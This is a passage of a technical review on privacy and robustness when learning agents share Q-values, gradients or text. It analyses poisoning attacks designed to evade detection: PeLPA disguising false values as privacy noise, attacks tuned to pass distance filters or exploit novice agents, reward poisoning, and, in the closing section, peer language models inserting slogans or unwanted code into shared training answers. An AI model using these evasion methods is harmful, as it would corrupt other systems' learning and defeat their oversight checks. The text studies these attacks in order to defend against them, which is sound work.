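The agents calculate the total through secret sharing. Each one splits its number into random pieces, keeps one piece and sends one to every other agent. In the example below, three agents have the numbers 5, 8 and 3 and use only the last two digits of any sum:

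| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 5 | 62 | 91 | 52 |
| B splits 8 | 17 | 40 | 51 |
| C splits 3 | 70 | 29 | 4 |
| Sum that each agent announces | 49 | 60 | 7 |

The announced sums add up to 116, and the last two digits, 16, are the correct total of 5 + 8 + 3. Any one piece is random and reveals nothing about the number it came from. PE-VDN does the same with much larger numbers and can preserve five decimal places.

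Secret sharing doesn't stop a trained network from revealing its training data through its behaviour. Gohari and colleagues therefore also train each network with DP-SGD, a standard method that caps the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise before the update. Its guarantee has a second number, δ, which allows for a small probability that the ordinary privacy limit fails. The original analysis of DP-SGD assumes a fixed dataset, but new experience keeps entering a replay buffer. Gohari and colleagues adapt the analysis by relying on the fact that an episode no longer affects training directly once it leaves the buffer.

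Gohari and colleagues tested PE-VDN in a StarCraft task with three agents against three enemies. Secret sharing alone made no noticeable difference to the win rate, and the agents did better than agents that learned independently. With differential privacy added, the agents reached 80% of ordinary VDN's win rate. The differentially private run shown in the paper had ε = 2.90 and δ = 0.00049. The noise made training unstable, so the researchers saved the best network so far and penalised later versions for moving far from it.

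This is a better trade-off than BRNES offers, but it doesn't fully protect privacy. The announced total is exact, and the noise in DP-SGD doesn't cover it. Any agent can subtract its own term from the total, so in a team of two it learns the other's term. In a larger team, all the agents but one can collude to find the last agent's term in the same way. The protection also depends on agents following the protocol, and nobody can check whether an agent reported its hidden number honestly.

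Advisors could also use secret sharing. A BRNES advisee uses only the average of the Q-values it receives for each action, so advisors could give it the sum without revealing any individual answer. The average would be accurate, and that step would need no noise. This would not protect an advisor who was the only one to answer, and it would rule out defences such as the median, which require each individual report.

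### Protecting whole trajectories

A sound guarantee for one Q-value or one position may not protect a route, because a route consists of many related values. *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (Chen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the positions that teammates send each other during a task. At each step, an agent reports either its true position or another position reachable from its last report, so nobody can reject a report as an impossible jump.

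In Chen and colleagues' main test, two agents had to pass each other through narrow corridors without colliding. Ordinary policies succeeded with a probability of 0.99 when the agents shared their true positions, but only 0.13 when they added noise at ε = 1. The researchers designed policies that depended less on the other agent's behaviour, and these succeeded with a probability of 0.92 despite the noise. In a second task, four servers had to coordinate repairs, and the new policies succeeded more than 87% of the time at the strictest setting.

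The improvement came from reducing the agents' need for the reports, which were no more accurate than before. In the corridor test, the formula gives an agent with five reachable cells about a 26% chance of reporting its true position, compared with 20% for a random choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with little dependence may not exist for tasks that need closer coordination. A trusted planner also designed the policies in advance, so the agents were not learning from each other.

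The guarantee covers the whole trajectory only in a limited sense. In the corridor test, it makes two trajectories hard to tell apart if they differ in at most three positions. For two routes that differ in 30 positions, composition raises the privacy budget from 1 to 10, so the method can hide a short detour much better than a completely different journey.

Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, give a privacy guarantee that covers any difference between two trajectories. They study games in which two players have opposite interests and a central learner chooses both policies. Each episode involves a new pair of users, whose states and rewards are private. The guarantee has two versions. Under joint differential privacy, the learner sees the true trajectories, but its recommendations to everyone else reveal little about any one pair. Under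 local differential privacy, users add noise to their data before sending it.

In the local version, users report how often each combination of state, actions and next state occurred at each step. They add Laplace noise with a scale of 2H/ε to every count, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps and ε = 1, the scale is 20, while each true count is either 0 or 1, so a single report is almost useless. To estimate how often one combination occurs with a standard error of five percentage points, the learner would need to average reports from about 320,000 episodes.

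Qiao and Wang prove how much this costs in regret, which measures how far the players' policies are from being unbeatable, added up over all episodes. With T steps in total, S states, and A and B actions for the two players, the upper limits are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Guarantee | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| None | √(H²SABT) |
| Joint | √(H²SABT) + H³S²AB/ε |
| Local | √(H²SABT) + S²AB√(H⁵T)/ε |

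Joint privacy adds regret that hardly grows as training continues, so it eventually becomes negligible next to the ordinary regret. The regret added by local privacy grows with √T, as fast as the ordinary regret, so its share of the total doesn't shrink with more training. In a small game with 25 states, four actions per player and ten steps per episode, the local-privacy term at ε = 1 is about 16,000 times the ordinary one. These are upper bounds and the actual regret could be much smaller, but Qiao and Wang report no experiments that measure it.

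They point out that earlier work on private communication between agents, including BRNES and PE-VDN, gives no such limits on regret. Their own method needs a central learner, which is a drawback for agents that advise each other. The joint version also requires everyone to trust that learner with their true trajectories.

### Noise that improves learning

Some methods use the same noise for purposes other than privacy. In differential advising, Ye and colleagues add Laplace noise to advice from a slightly different state. They treat two similar states like two databases that differ in one record. They argue that if noise makes the answers from two such databases nearly indistinguishable, it can also make advice from one state usable in the other.

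This noise does not protect anyone's privacy, because the advisor sends its true Q-values and the advisee adds the noise only after receiving them. A curious advisee could read the values before changing them. If the advice is for exactly the same state, the advisee adds no noise.

The amount of noise is also only an estimate. In the robot task, the reward is 10 for finding a target and −5 for hitting an obstacle, a difference of 15. Ye and colleagues multiply this difference by a learning rate of 0.2 to get a sensitivity of 3. As with Hossain and La's noise, this sensitivity describes the effect of one update, but the Q-values of two similar states can differ by more.

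Differential advising needed up to 10% fewer steps than AdhocTD, which accepts advice only for the same state. It isn't clear that the noise caused this improvement, because differential advising also shares Q-values whereas AdhocTD shares actions, and Ye and colleagues did not test a version that reused advice from similar states without noise. Their theorem gives little support either. Under the theorem, noise increases the average reward with a probability of at least 1 − β, but the guaranteed increase is positive only if β is greater than one half. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only with a probability of less than 50%.

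Hossain and colleagues describe BRNES as 1.41 times faster than a "private" framework, by which they mean differential advising. They acknowledge elsewhere that differential advising adds noise only to improve learning, so the comparison doesn't show that BRNES is faster than another method that protects privacy.

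## How privacy noise makes false Q-values harder to detect

The noise that stops a curious advisee from learning an advisor's true Q-values also makes it harder for an honest advisee to notice false ones. An unusual report may be a lie or an honest value with a lot of noise. Once honest agents add noise, a detector has to accept larger deviations, so a malicious advisor can report Q-values that are further from the true ones without being detected.

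### A threshold before and after noise

Suppose an advisee knows from past advice that the good action in some state usually has a Q-value of 6 and the bad one 3. Honest advisors' values stay within 1 of these figures, so the advisee rejects anything further away. Without being rejected, a malicious advisor can raise the bad action's value only to 4 and lower the good action's only to 5, so the good action still has the higher value.

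Now the honest advisors start to add Laplace noise with an average size of 1. If the advisee keeps its threshold at 1, it rejects about 37% of honest values. To reject only 1%, it has to raise the threshold to 4.6, and the malicious advisor can then easily reverse the ranking:

| Average size of the noise | Threshold | Highest report for the bad action (usually 3) | Lowest report for the good action (usually 6) |
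|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 | −3.2 |

The thresholds in the rows with noise don't account for ordinary differences between honest advisors, which would widen them further. Even the noise in the last row gives little privacy. For Q-values between 0 and 10, the standard rule sets the average noise at 10/ε, so noise of 2 corresponds to ε = 5 for each value. At ε = 1, the threshold would be 46, and the detector would accept every possible Q-value.

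Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues (2020) analysed the conflict between privacy and attack detection for road sensors and smart meters in *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy*. In their introductory example, consecutive readings never differ by more than c, but the monitor has to raise its limit to 1.1c because of privacy noise. An attacker can then add more bias to each reading. It can also send an occasional extreme value, because honest readings now sometimes set off the alarm too. In their model, the bias an attacker can add at a given risk of detection is proportional to the noise, so halving ε doubles both.

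By definition, differential privacy also limits how well any detector can identify false Q-values from a single message. If a malicious advisor puts false Q-values through the same noise procedure as everyone else, no message becomes more than e^ε times as likely as it would be with true Q-values. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest messages can therefore catch at most 2.7% of these false messages at ε = 1, and 1.1% at ε = 0.1.

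A detector can do better by combining messages. Giraldo and colleagues propose a test that compares how likely each reading is under honest noise and under the worst attack the defender expects, then adds up the evidence until it crosses a threshold. For example, if the noise has an average size of 1 and a lying agent inflates one Q-value by 1, the mean of its reports is typically three standard errors too high after 18 messages.

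However, the same averaging would reveal an honest advisor's true Q-value. Advisors could prevent this by repeating a stored answer, but then the advisee couldn't use averages to detect false Q-values either. The Q-values of learning agents also keep changing, so the advisee may not know what the average should be.

### PeLPA

Hossain and La designed PeLPA, a "privacy-exploiting local poisoning attack", for agents that share noisy Q-values. The malicious advisor adds false noise that resembles ordinary privacy noise but pushes the advisee towards a bad action. It varies the strength of the false noise and keeps every value it reports within the range of possible rewards, so a simple range check does not detect the attack.

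The attacker can control either an advisor or the link between two agents. It knows ε and the type of noise, which is realistic because agents would normally agree on these openly. The published algorithm also uses the advisee's own Q-values, which an advisor would not normally see. The advisor could ask the advisee for advice, but the answers would be noisy.

Hossain and La tested PeLPA in three grid worlds: a 5 × 5 grid with five agents, a 10 × 10 grid with ten, and a 15 × 15 grid with 20. In each world, none, 20% or 40% of the agents were malicious. All runs used ε = 1, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. They give exact figures for the medium world:

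| Malicious agents | Average steps to goal after 5,000 episodes | Episodes needed for the best average reward | Episodes until Q-values settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

With 20% malicious agents, the others needed 51% more steps to reach the goal, and with 40% they needed 64% more. Most of the slowdown came from the first two attackers, since doubling their number added only about one more step. The attack worked even though advisees used the blending defence from BRNES and gave advice a weight of only 10%, compared with 15% in the BRNES experiments.

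Hossain and La describe the last column as the time until the Q-values came very close to their optimal values. But agents with nearly optimal Q-values should not still need 51% more steps at episode 5,000. The column may instead show when the Q-values stopped changing, in which case the attacked agents had settled on worse ones.

### Harm and concealment

These results are good evidence that false Q-values can harm learning when honest agents add privacy noise. The runs without attackers used the same noise, so the noise alone can't explain the difference. The evidence that PeLPA escapes detection is much weaker.

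Hossain and La examined detection separately, on 100 random numbers instead of Q-values from learning agents. With a fixed threshold, privacy noise caused many false alarms. A wider threshold removed them, but false noise then increased the overall error without increasing the number of outliers.

This illustrates the principle, but 100 numbers are too few to measure a low detection rate. If an attack tripled the share of outliers from 1% to 3%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one outlier about 19% of the time. Random numbers also lack patterns that a detector could use in a real Q-table, such as the relationship between the values of neighbouring cells.

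The results for the learning runs include no detection rate, and it isn't clear that the runs used a detector. The list of settings contains thresholds of 100 and 100,000. These are probably limits on visit counts, for which BRNES uses the same symbols. They would be meaningless as limits on Q-values, because the largest reward was 10.

Hossain and La also did not run the same attack without privacy noise, so their results can't show how much the noise helped it. A better test would run the attack with and without noise, set the detector to the same false-alarm rate each time, and report both the share of false Q-values caught and the effect on learning. It would also vary ε. Hossain and La write that a smaller ε gives the attacker larger gains, but all their learning results use ε = 1.

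A similar comparison exists for federated learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, planted backdoors in image classifiers while honest participants added privacy noise. They compared malicious participants that also added the noise with ones that left it out. These are the results for two defences when four of 30 participants were malicious:

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted, without noise | Malicious updates accepted, with noise | Attack success, without noise | Attack success, with noise |
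|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | 99.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSight | 34% | 100% | 57.9% | 75.7% |
| Flame | 2% | 29% | 11.2% | 30.4% |

Noise weakened the attack when there was no defence, but it helped the attack succeed more often against DeepSight and Flame by hiding the malicious updates. Noise didn't help against every defence. Krum, for example, accepted nearly all the malicious updates without it. The experiment supports the idea behind PeLPA, although a detector has far more numbers to examine in a classifier's update than in an answer with four Q-values.

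### Why one lie can outweigh many honest answers

Privacy noise can also increase the effect of a false report. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain this with a survey in which every true answer is +1 or −1. Suppose people report their true answer 55% of the time and the opposite 45% of the time, which corresponds to a privacy budget of about 0.2. The average report is then only a tenth of the true average, so the organiser multiplies it by ten, which also multiplies the effect of every false report. If 50 of 1,000 people change their reports from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by 1.0 instead of 0.1.

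Cheu and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every local method in which each user sends a message without further interaction. If m of the n users are malicious, the error they can cause grows in proportion to m/(εn). Estimates of how often each of d items occurs are even more vulnerable, because an attacker who controls a fraction of roughly ε/√d of the users can make the result useless. Ignoring constants, that is 1% of users for 10,000 items at ε = 1.

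BRNES doesn't scale up the noisy answers, but a liar still gains an advantage because the noise narrows the gap between the honest averages. In the earlier example with ε = 1 and true Q-values of 6, 3, 2 and 1, honest reports average 3.2 for the best action and 3.0 for the second-best. A liar that skips the noise and swaps the two true values reports 3 and 6. With four honest advisors and one such liar, the average advice is 3.2 for the best action and 3.6 for the second-best, so the wrong action scores higher. Without privacy noise, the averages would have been 5.4 and 3.6.

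By the same calculation, one liar can outweigh 15 honest advisors. If it had to put its swapped values through the same noise procedure as the honest advisors, it would cancel out only one of them. This matches a theoretical result in *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2022). When false data enter before the noise, the ordinary estimation method can be robust without changes, but when they enter afterwards, a new method is needed.

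Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, demonstrated the problem in systems that find the most popular items, such as homepages or emojis. By adding 5% fake users, they moved ten unpopular items into the top 15. In a related task, estimating how common each item is, they tested two defences. Normalisation forces the estimated shares to be non-negative and add up to 1, and a detector removes users whose reports share a suspicious pattern. The figures show how much the attack raised the combined share of ten target items, where 1 means 100 percentage points:

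| Privacy method | No defence | Normalisation | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 2.72 | 0.43 | Not applicable |
| OUE, which sends a list of noisy bits | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0 |
| OLH, which sends a noisy hash value | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 |

BRNES also uses randomized response. The detector can't work on randomized response because each report is a single item that an honest user could have sent. The detector worked well for OUE, but a modified attack with more varied reports evaded it.

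Post-processing can even help the attacker. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* that a common correction step greatly amplified their attack, giving each malicious user five to ten times the influence of a normal one. Weaker privacy isn't a complete solution either, because the attacks on mean and variance estimates reported in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) work better when ε is large.

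### Verifying the noise and limiting its effect

Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing honest randomisation where manipulation is a concern. An advisor can't simply reveal its noise, because the advisee could subtract it. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, solve this for counting queries with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A version for Q-values could work as follows:

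1. The advisor locks in its Q-value and a secret random number with a cryptographic commitment, so it can't change them later.
2. The advisee sends a random number of its own.
3. The two numbers together determine the noise. The advisor sends the noisy Q-value and a proof that it followed the procedure.

This prevents the advisor from choosing the noise and the advisee from working it out. *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (2021) applies the same principle to local differential privacy and needs only lightweight cryptography. In the BRNES example, this would limit a lying advisor to cancelling out one honest advisor instead of outweighing 15.

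An advisor could still lock in a false Q-value. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) addresses false inputs by having a trusted component sign the original data. That could work for a sensor reading, but a Q-value is the result of thousands of updates. The advisor would also have to prove it calculated the value correctly from signed experience, which would probably take too much computation for a small robot.

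Cheu and colleagues also recommend cryptographic methods, such as secret sharing, that combine many users' data before anyone sees it. Advisors could then add much less noise in total, which would make false values easier to detect, but each advisor would have to prove that its hidden value lay within the permitted range.

The receiver can also limit each participant's influence. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a server that caps the size of every update, combines the updates and then adds noise to the result. Here the noise helps security, because no small group can have much effect on the model. The server adds the noise itself, so a malicious participant can't replace it with noise of its own.

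Few studies have tested these ideas in reinforcement learning. BRNES comes closest, but Hossain and colleagues tested it only against the attacker that shuffles Q-values, not against one that imitates the noise. In Hossain and La's experiments, blending alone didn't stop PeLPA, and they tested no other defence against it.

*Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) studies agents that share what they learn about a common set of slot machines. One of its algorithms protects privacy and another tolerates Byzantine agents, but neither does both. *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (2023) combines the two protections for a related problem with a single learner. In its upper bound on regret, privacy multiplies the term for corrupted rewards by 1 + 1/ε, which is 2 at ε = 1 and 11 at ε = 0.1. Neither problem has a sequence of states,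 so these results don't show how a false value would spread through a Q-table.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) gives each agent in a traffic-light network a suspicion score and can cut communication with the agents it flags. Its attackers corrupt observations and actions, not noisy Q-values. No published study appears to have tested verifiable noise on shared Q-values or measured how often any detector catches PeLPA while agents are learning.

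## Robust aggregation in federated and consensus-based learning

A receiver that can't tell which messages are false can still limit the influence of each one through its aggregation rule, which determines how it combines messages from several peers. Researchers have developed such rules mainly for federated learning, where a server combines the agents' gradients, parameters or value estimates, and for consensus learning, where neighbours average their estimates until the estimates converge across the network. Both settings have proven guarantees against Byzantine agents, but the proofs assume that honest agents send similar messages, which is often untrue when agents share Q-values.

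### How one agent can steer a network

Plain averaging fails against a single stubborn agent, meaning one that never updates its estimate. Suppose five connected agents each hold an estimate, and in every round four of them replace their estimate with the average of all five. The four start at 0, while the fifth always reports 10. The four move to 2 after one round, 3.6 after two and 8.9 after ten, and continue towards 10.

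Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, exploited this weakness in an established actor-critic method. Each agent receives a private reward, and the agents learn to maximise the team's average reward. At every step, an agent updates its estimates of the team's reward and of the value of each state, then averages the parameters of these estimates with its neighbours'. The adversary updates its own parameters but does not average them with its neighbours'.

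Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's estimates then converge to the adversary's, so the honest agents learn policies that serve the adversary's reward. The honest agents still correct their estimates using their own rewards, but their learning rates shrink towards zero while the averaging does not weaken. The adversary can also invent its rewards and so choose the objective that the others pursue.

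In a test on a 6 × 6 grid, five agents each had to reach a target cell without colliding. After 200 episodes of training without an adversary, all five reached their targets. With one adversary in the group, only the adversary reached its target.

### Median, trimmed mean and distance filter

The simplest remedy is to replace the average. Suppose four honest agents report 5.8, 6, 6 and 6.2, and a fifth agent lies. The table shows the combined value for an obvious lie and a modest one:

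| Rule | Liar reports 100 | Liar reports 6.9 | Share of attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.8 | 6.18 | None |
| Median | 6 | 6 | Under half |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest value | 6.07 | 6.07 | As many as it drops at each end, always under half |
| Distance filter, dropping values more than 1 from the centre | 6 | 6.18 | Under half, if honest values lie close together |

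Tolerating attackers here means limiting the error, not removing it. A slightly falsified value passes the distance filter and has the same effect as it would without the filter.

Messages with many parameters are harder to protect, because a combination of parameters can be badly wrong even when each one looks reasonable. A server that takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately can therefore fail to remove the error. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and three honest agents, whose rewards in the first state are 1, 2 and 3. The agents estimate the average reward with a two-parameter formula and trim each parameter separately. A Byzantine agent that always sends the same pair of parameters can push their estimate for the first state above 3, the highest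 reward any honest agent receives there.

Their solution uses the fact that all agents describe a state by the same features. An honest update can only move the parameters along one known direction, by an amount that depends on the agent's estimation error. The receiver therefore reduces each neighbour's message to that estimated error, a single number, and trims the errors instead. A Byzantine agent can send any parameters, but they affect the receiver only through this number.

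### Conditions on the network

In this resilient method, each agent discards up to H of the values above its own and up to H of those below it, where H is the largest number of Byzantine agents that the designers expect. Trimming also removes honest values that happen to be unusual. For example, one group of honest agents may have agreed on 2 and another on 8, with each agent connected to just one member of the other group. At H = 1, every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree.

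The network must therefore be "(2H + 1)-robust", which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside that group. With one Byzantine agent (H = 1), that is three outside neighbours. If every agent is connected to every other, this requires at least 4H + 1 agents, so fewer than a quarter of them can be Byzantine. The median's limit of one half is thus too high for a network without a server.

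Under these conditions, the honest agents' estimates converge to a shared value near the correct one, provided the Byzantine agents' behaviour eventually stabilises. The remaining error grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards and disappears if they all receive the same reward.

Figura and colleagues tested a version with neural networks on a 6 × 6 grid with five agents, the smallest number that can meet the condition for H = 1. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over five runs. In separate tests, the adversary pursued only its own reward, sent constant parameters, or trained its messages to lower the others' rewards. The honest agents performed poorly against all three types without trimming and learned nearly optimal policies with it. Trimming barely reduced performance when every agent was honest. No test included two adversaries at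 once. The networks' hidden layers still used the ordinary trimmed mean, so they may still have the weakness in the two-state example.

### A server that filters gradients

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, built a distance filter for agents that each practise in their own copy of the same environment. Their method, FedPG-BR, works in rounds:

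1. The server sends its current policy to every agent.
2. Each agent records a batch of rollouts with that policy and sends back a gradient.
3. The server finds the gradients that have more than half of all the gradients close by, and picks the one nearest to their average as the centre.
4. It discards every gradient too far from the centre and averages the rest.

The cutoff for "too far" depends on σ, the maximum distance between the true gradient and a gradient from one honest rollout. Two honest gradients are at most 2σ apart, so a radius of 2σ keeps every honest agent. Any malicious gradient that the server keeps is at most 3σ from the true one. The server first tries a smaller radius, which halves when each agent records four times as many rollouts. It uses 2σ only if the smaller radius excludes too many agents.

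Fan and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them Byzantine, on a simulated running robot. The Byzantine agents sent random gradients, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. Without a filter, each attack made the ten agents learn worse than a single agent, and random actions stopped learning completely. With the filter, the group did about as well as ten honest agents. Performance fell only slightly in a harder test on three tasks, where the attackers knew the filter, estimated σ from their own gradients and together sent a vector designed to barely pass the filter.

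These experiments suggest that joining a group with three Byzantine agents in ten is worthwhile, but the proof doesn't show this. For such a group, the part of the proven error bound that comes from noisy gradients is at least 30 times as large as the bound for one agent learning alone, as calculated from the published formula. The server must also see each agent's gradient separately, and a single gradient can reveal the transitions used to compute it.

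Later work measured the cost of adversaries more precisely. According to *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024), the data each agent needs is roughly proportional to

1/N + f²/N²

where N is the number of agents and f the number of adversaries. With 100 agents, ten adversaries double the requirement and 30 multiply it by ten, which is still about a tenth of what a lone agent would need. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit and takes little more computation than plain averaging. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) extends the guarantees to agents without a server.

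### Attacks that stay inside the filter

A distance filter limits the size of an error but not its direction. If three of ten gradients each lie 3σ from the true gradient, they can shift the average by 0.9σ, enough to reverse it when the true gradient is smaller than that. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack in which malicious agents choose their messages to maximize the change in the combined update's direction, rather than the distance it moves. The attack significantly corrupted several Byzantine-robust aggregation rules, but the attacker has to know which rule the server uses. The paper's defence, an ensemble of several policies, provably resists poisoning under mild assumptions.

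An attacker can also follow the protocol and corrupt only its own rewards. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) describes an attack in which one agent works out which changes to its recorded rewards would most reduce its policy's performance, makes them within a fixed budget, and then trains and reports as usual. A budget of 1, spread evenly over 100 steps, changes each reward by just 0.1. If the agents also share critics, the networks that estimate values, the attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards to plan the attack and a public one on the false rewards to send to the server.

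Ma and colleagues prove that poisoning a single round can lower the group's performance when the server uses plain averaging. The guaranteed drop shrinks to about a quarter when the number of agents doubles. In their experiments, one agent attacked throughout 200 rounds on tasks ranging from CartPole to HalfCheetah, with an attack budget of 1 or 100. The attack consistently reduced performance and did more damage than random reward changes or an adapted single-agent attack.

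Ma and colleagues argue that Byzantine failures are a weak model compared with carefully designed attacks. But a Byzantine agent may send anything, including the update that their attacker sends, so Fan and colleagues' guarantee covers the attack whenever its assumptions hold. Ma and colleagues didn't test Fan and colleagues' filter, because its server needs access to the environment. They instead tested a defence that weights agents by estimated reliability. It remains unclear how much harm poisoned rewards can do while the resulting gradient stays within the filter's radius.

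### Honest agents with different experience

In Fan and colleagues' method, every honest agent calculates gradients for the policy the server has just sent. In the consensus methods, every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions at every step. Neither setting includes honest agents that are novices. Agents that advise each other, by contrast, learn from separate histories, so their Q-values can differ widely even when the correct value is the same for all of them.

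If an action is worth 10 and agents start from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, an honest agent reports 4.1 after five visits and 9.95 after 50. A filter that accepts only values within 2 of the experienced agents' 9.95 would reject the honest novice and keep a liar that reports 8. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) reports a similar mistake. Its defence marked an honest agent as a probable adversary at the start of training and corrected this later.

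Leaving out the novice's report does little harm, because the report is inaccurate anyway. Novices cause a bigger problem by giving a liar cover. In the next example the good action is worth 10 and the bad one 6. Two honest agents have tried both actions 50 times and two have tried them five times. The liar copies the novices' value for the good action and the experienced agents' value for the bad one:

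| | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Each experienced agent | 9.95 | 5.97 |
| Each novice | 4.1 | 2.46 |
| Liar | 4.1 | 5.97 |
| Average of all five | 6.44 | 4.57 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 6.05 | 4.80 |
| Median | 4.1 | 5.97 |

In this example, one liar among five advisors makes the median favour the bad action by sending only numbers that honest advisors also sent. The plain average still ranks the actions correctly, although a more exaggerated lie would make it rank them wrongly. The median can withstand two liars in five only when the honest advisors agree, as in the earlier example of BRNES's weighted blending.

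BRNES avoids part of this problem by accident, because its 100-visit threshold for advisees means honest advisors have visited the state even more often. But its agents make few random moves, so after 100 visits an agent may have tried a non-preferred action only twice and still have little experience with it.

### Estimating from the same table

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, proved that federated Q-learning can reach the optimal values despite a small fraction of adversaries. The method uses the median of means, which splits data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, then dealt directly with agents whose visit counts differ. Each round has four steps:

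1. The server sends everyone the same Q-table, which stays fixed for the round.
2. Each agent explores. For every action it tries, it averages r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over its visits, taking the next state's value from the server's table.
3. The server combines the agents' averages for each action with a trimmed mean.
4. It moves its own table towards the result.

This removes the novice's bias, because its report no longer depends on its starting value. If the action always earns the same reward and leads to the same state, five visits give the same average as 50, and a false report of 8 becomes the outlier. If the outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 2, the novice's average has a standard error of 0.89 and the experienced agent's 0.28, so the novice's report is still less precise.

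With N agents, of which a fraction c is corrupted, and T steps per agent, the proven error is roughly

1/√(λNT) + c/√(λT)

where λ is how often agents visit the least-visited action. Both terms shrink as the honest agents collect more data, so the attackers' influence eventually vanishes. The terms are equal when c is 1/√N, which is ten adversaries among 100 agents, the same threshold as for policy gradients. Maity and Mitra also prove that some error proportional to c/√T is unavoidable under any rule.

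In a simulated problem with 100 states and 50 actions, plain averaging became useless when two of 2,000 agents sent extreme values. The trimmed version remained stable in a separate test with up to 20% of agents corrupted. With five corrupted agents, the results were almost the same whether those agents sent huge numbers, stayed within one standard deviation of the honest average, or chose the more damaging of two extreme values for each entry.

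They also tested four standard tasks with 3,200 agents. The figures show the largest error in the final Q-table:

| Task | No corrupted agents | 1% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| FrozenLake | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blackjack | 0.153 | 0.173 |

More agents could make up for this loss. In all four tasks, 4,800 agents with 1% corrupted were more accurate than 1,600 honest ones. But each agent received one sample of every action per round, so the tests included no novices.

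The guarantee also requires far more agents and data than the grid-world experiments used. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, all visited equally often, and a 5% chance of failure, the published conditions require more than 50 agents, each visiting every action more than 3,000 times per round. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a team of ten robots, although the method may still work with fewer agents and less data because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

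Peers without a server would have to adapt the method. An advisee could send its advisors its own Q-values for the possible next states and ask them to average over these values, but this would reveal part of its Q-table. None of these studies tests such an exchange.

### Self-reported visit counts

Maity and Mitra's trimmed mean gives an average over five visits the same weight as an average over 50. Weighting each average by its number of visits would use the data better. In the novice example, the reports of the two experienced agents and two novices for the good action have a plain average of 7.0 and a visit-weighted average of 9.4.

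Agents report their own visit counts, however, so a liar that claims 500 visits would get 82% of the total weight. Applied to these counts, Chen and colleagues' cap on large batches of transitions, described earlier, would treat the 500 as 50 and reduce the liar's share to 31%. A weighted median, the value at which the reports on either side carry equal weight, would then rank the two actions correctly. But if only one honest agent had 50 visits and three had five, the cap would reduce every count to five. The honest agent with 50 visits would lose its extra weight along with the liar, and the median for the good action would fall to 4.1.

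The same problem affects states that only some agents have visited. Maity and Mitra extend their guarantee to this case by combining reports only from agents that can observe the action in question, and they require a majority of those agents to be honest. A team of 100 agents with ten adversaries would fail this condition if only three agents could reach a remote aisle and two of them were malicious. The server also has to know which agents can observe each action. If agents declared where they had been, all ten adversaries could claim to know the aisle and outnumber the honest agents that did.

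A receiver can reject visit counts that add up to more than the number of steps the agent has taken. This doesn't stop an agent from falsely claiming that all its visits were to the few states where it wants influence. The receiver could ask for the underlying transitions as proof, but these would reveal the agent's route, and the agent could forge them too.

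## Poisoned rollouts shared between language models

Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median of several Q-values, don't directly apply to language models that learn from each other, because these models mostly exchange text, which has no median. A dishonest peer can send an answer that reaches the correct result but also contains a slogan, a false statement or unwanted code. A model that trains on this answer may also learn the added content.

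### How separately trained models share answers

In SAPO, the swarm method that the company Gensyn published in 2025, each node trains its own model and shares its answers as plain text, eight for each question. In the controlled experiments, a receiving node did the following:

1. It discarded answers with an advantage of zero, which teach the model nothing.
2. It drew a fixed number of the remaining samples at random and added them to its own.
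3. It split the text into its own model's tokens and calculated how likely its model would have been to write each one.
4. It scored the answers and trained on them as if its own model had written them, however unlikely that was.

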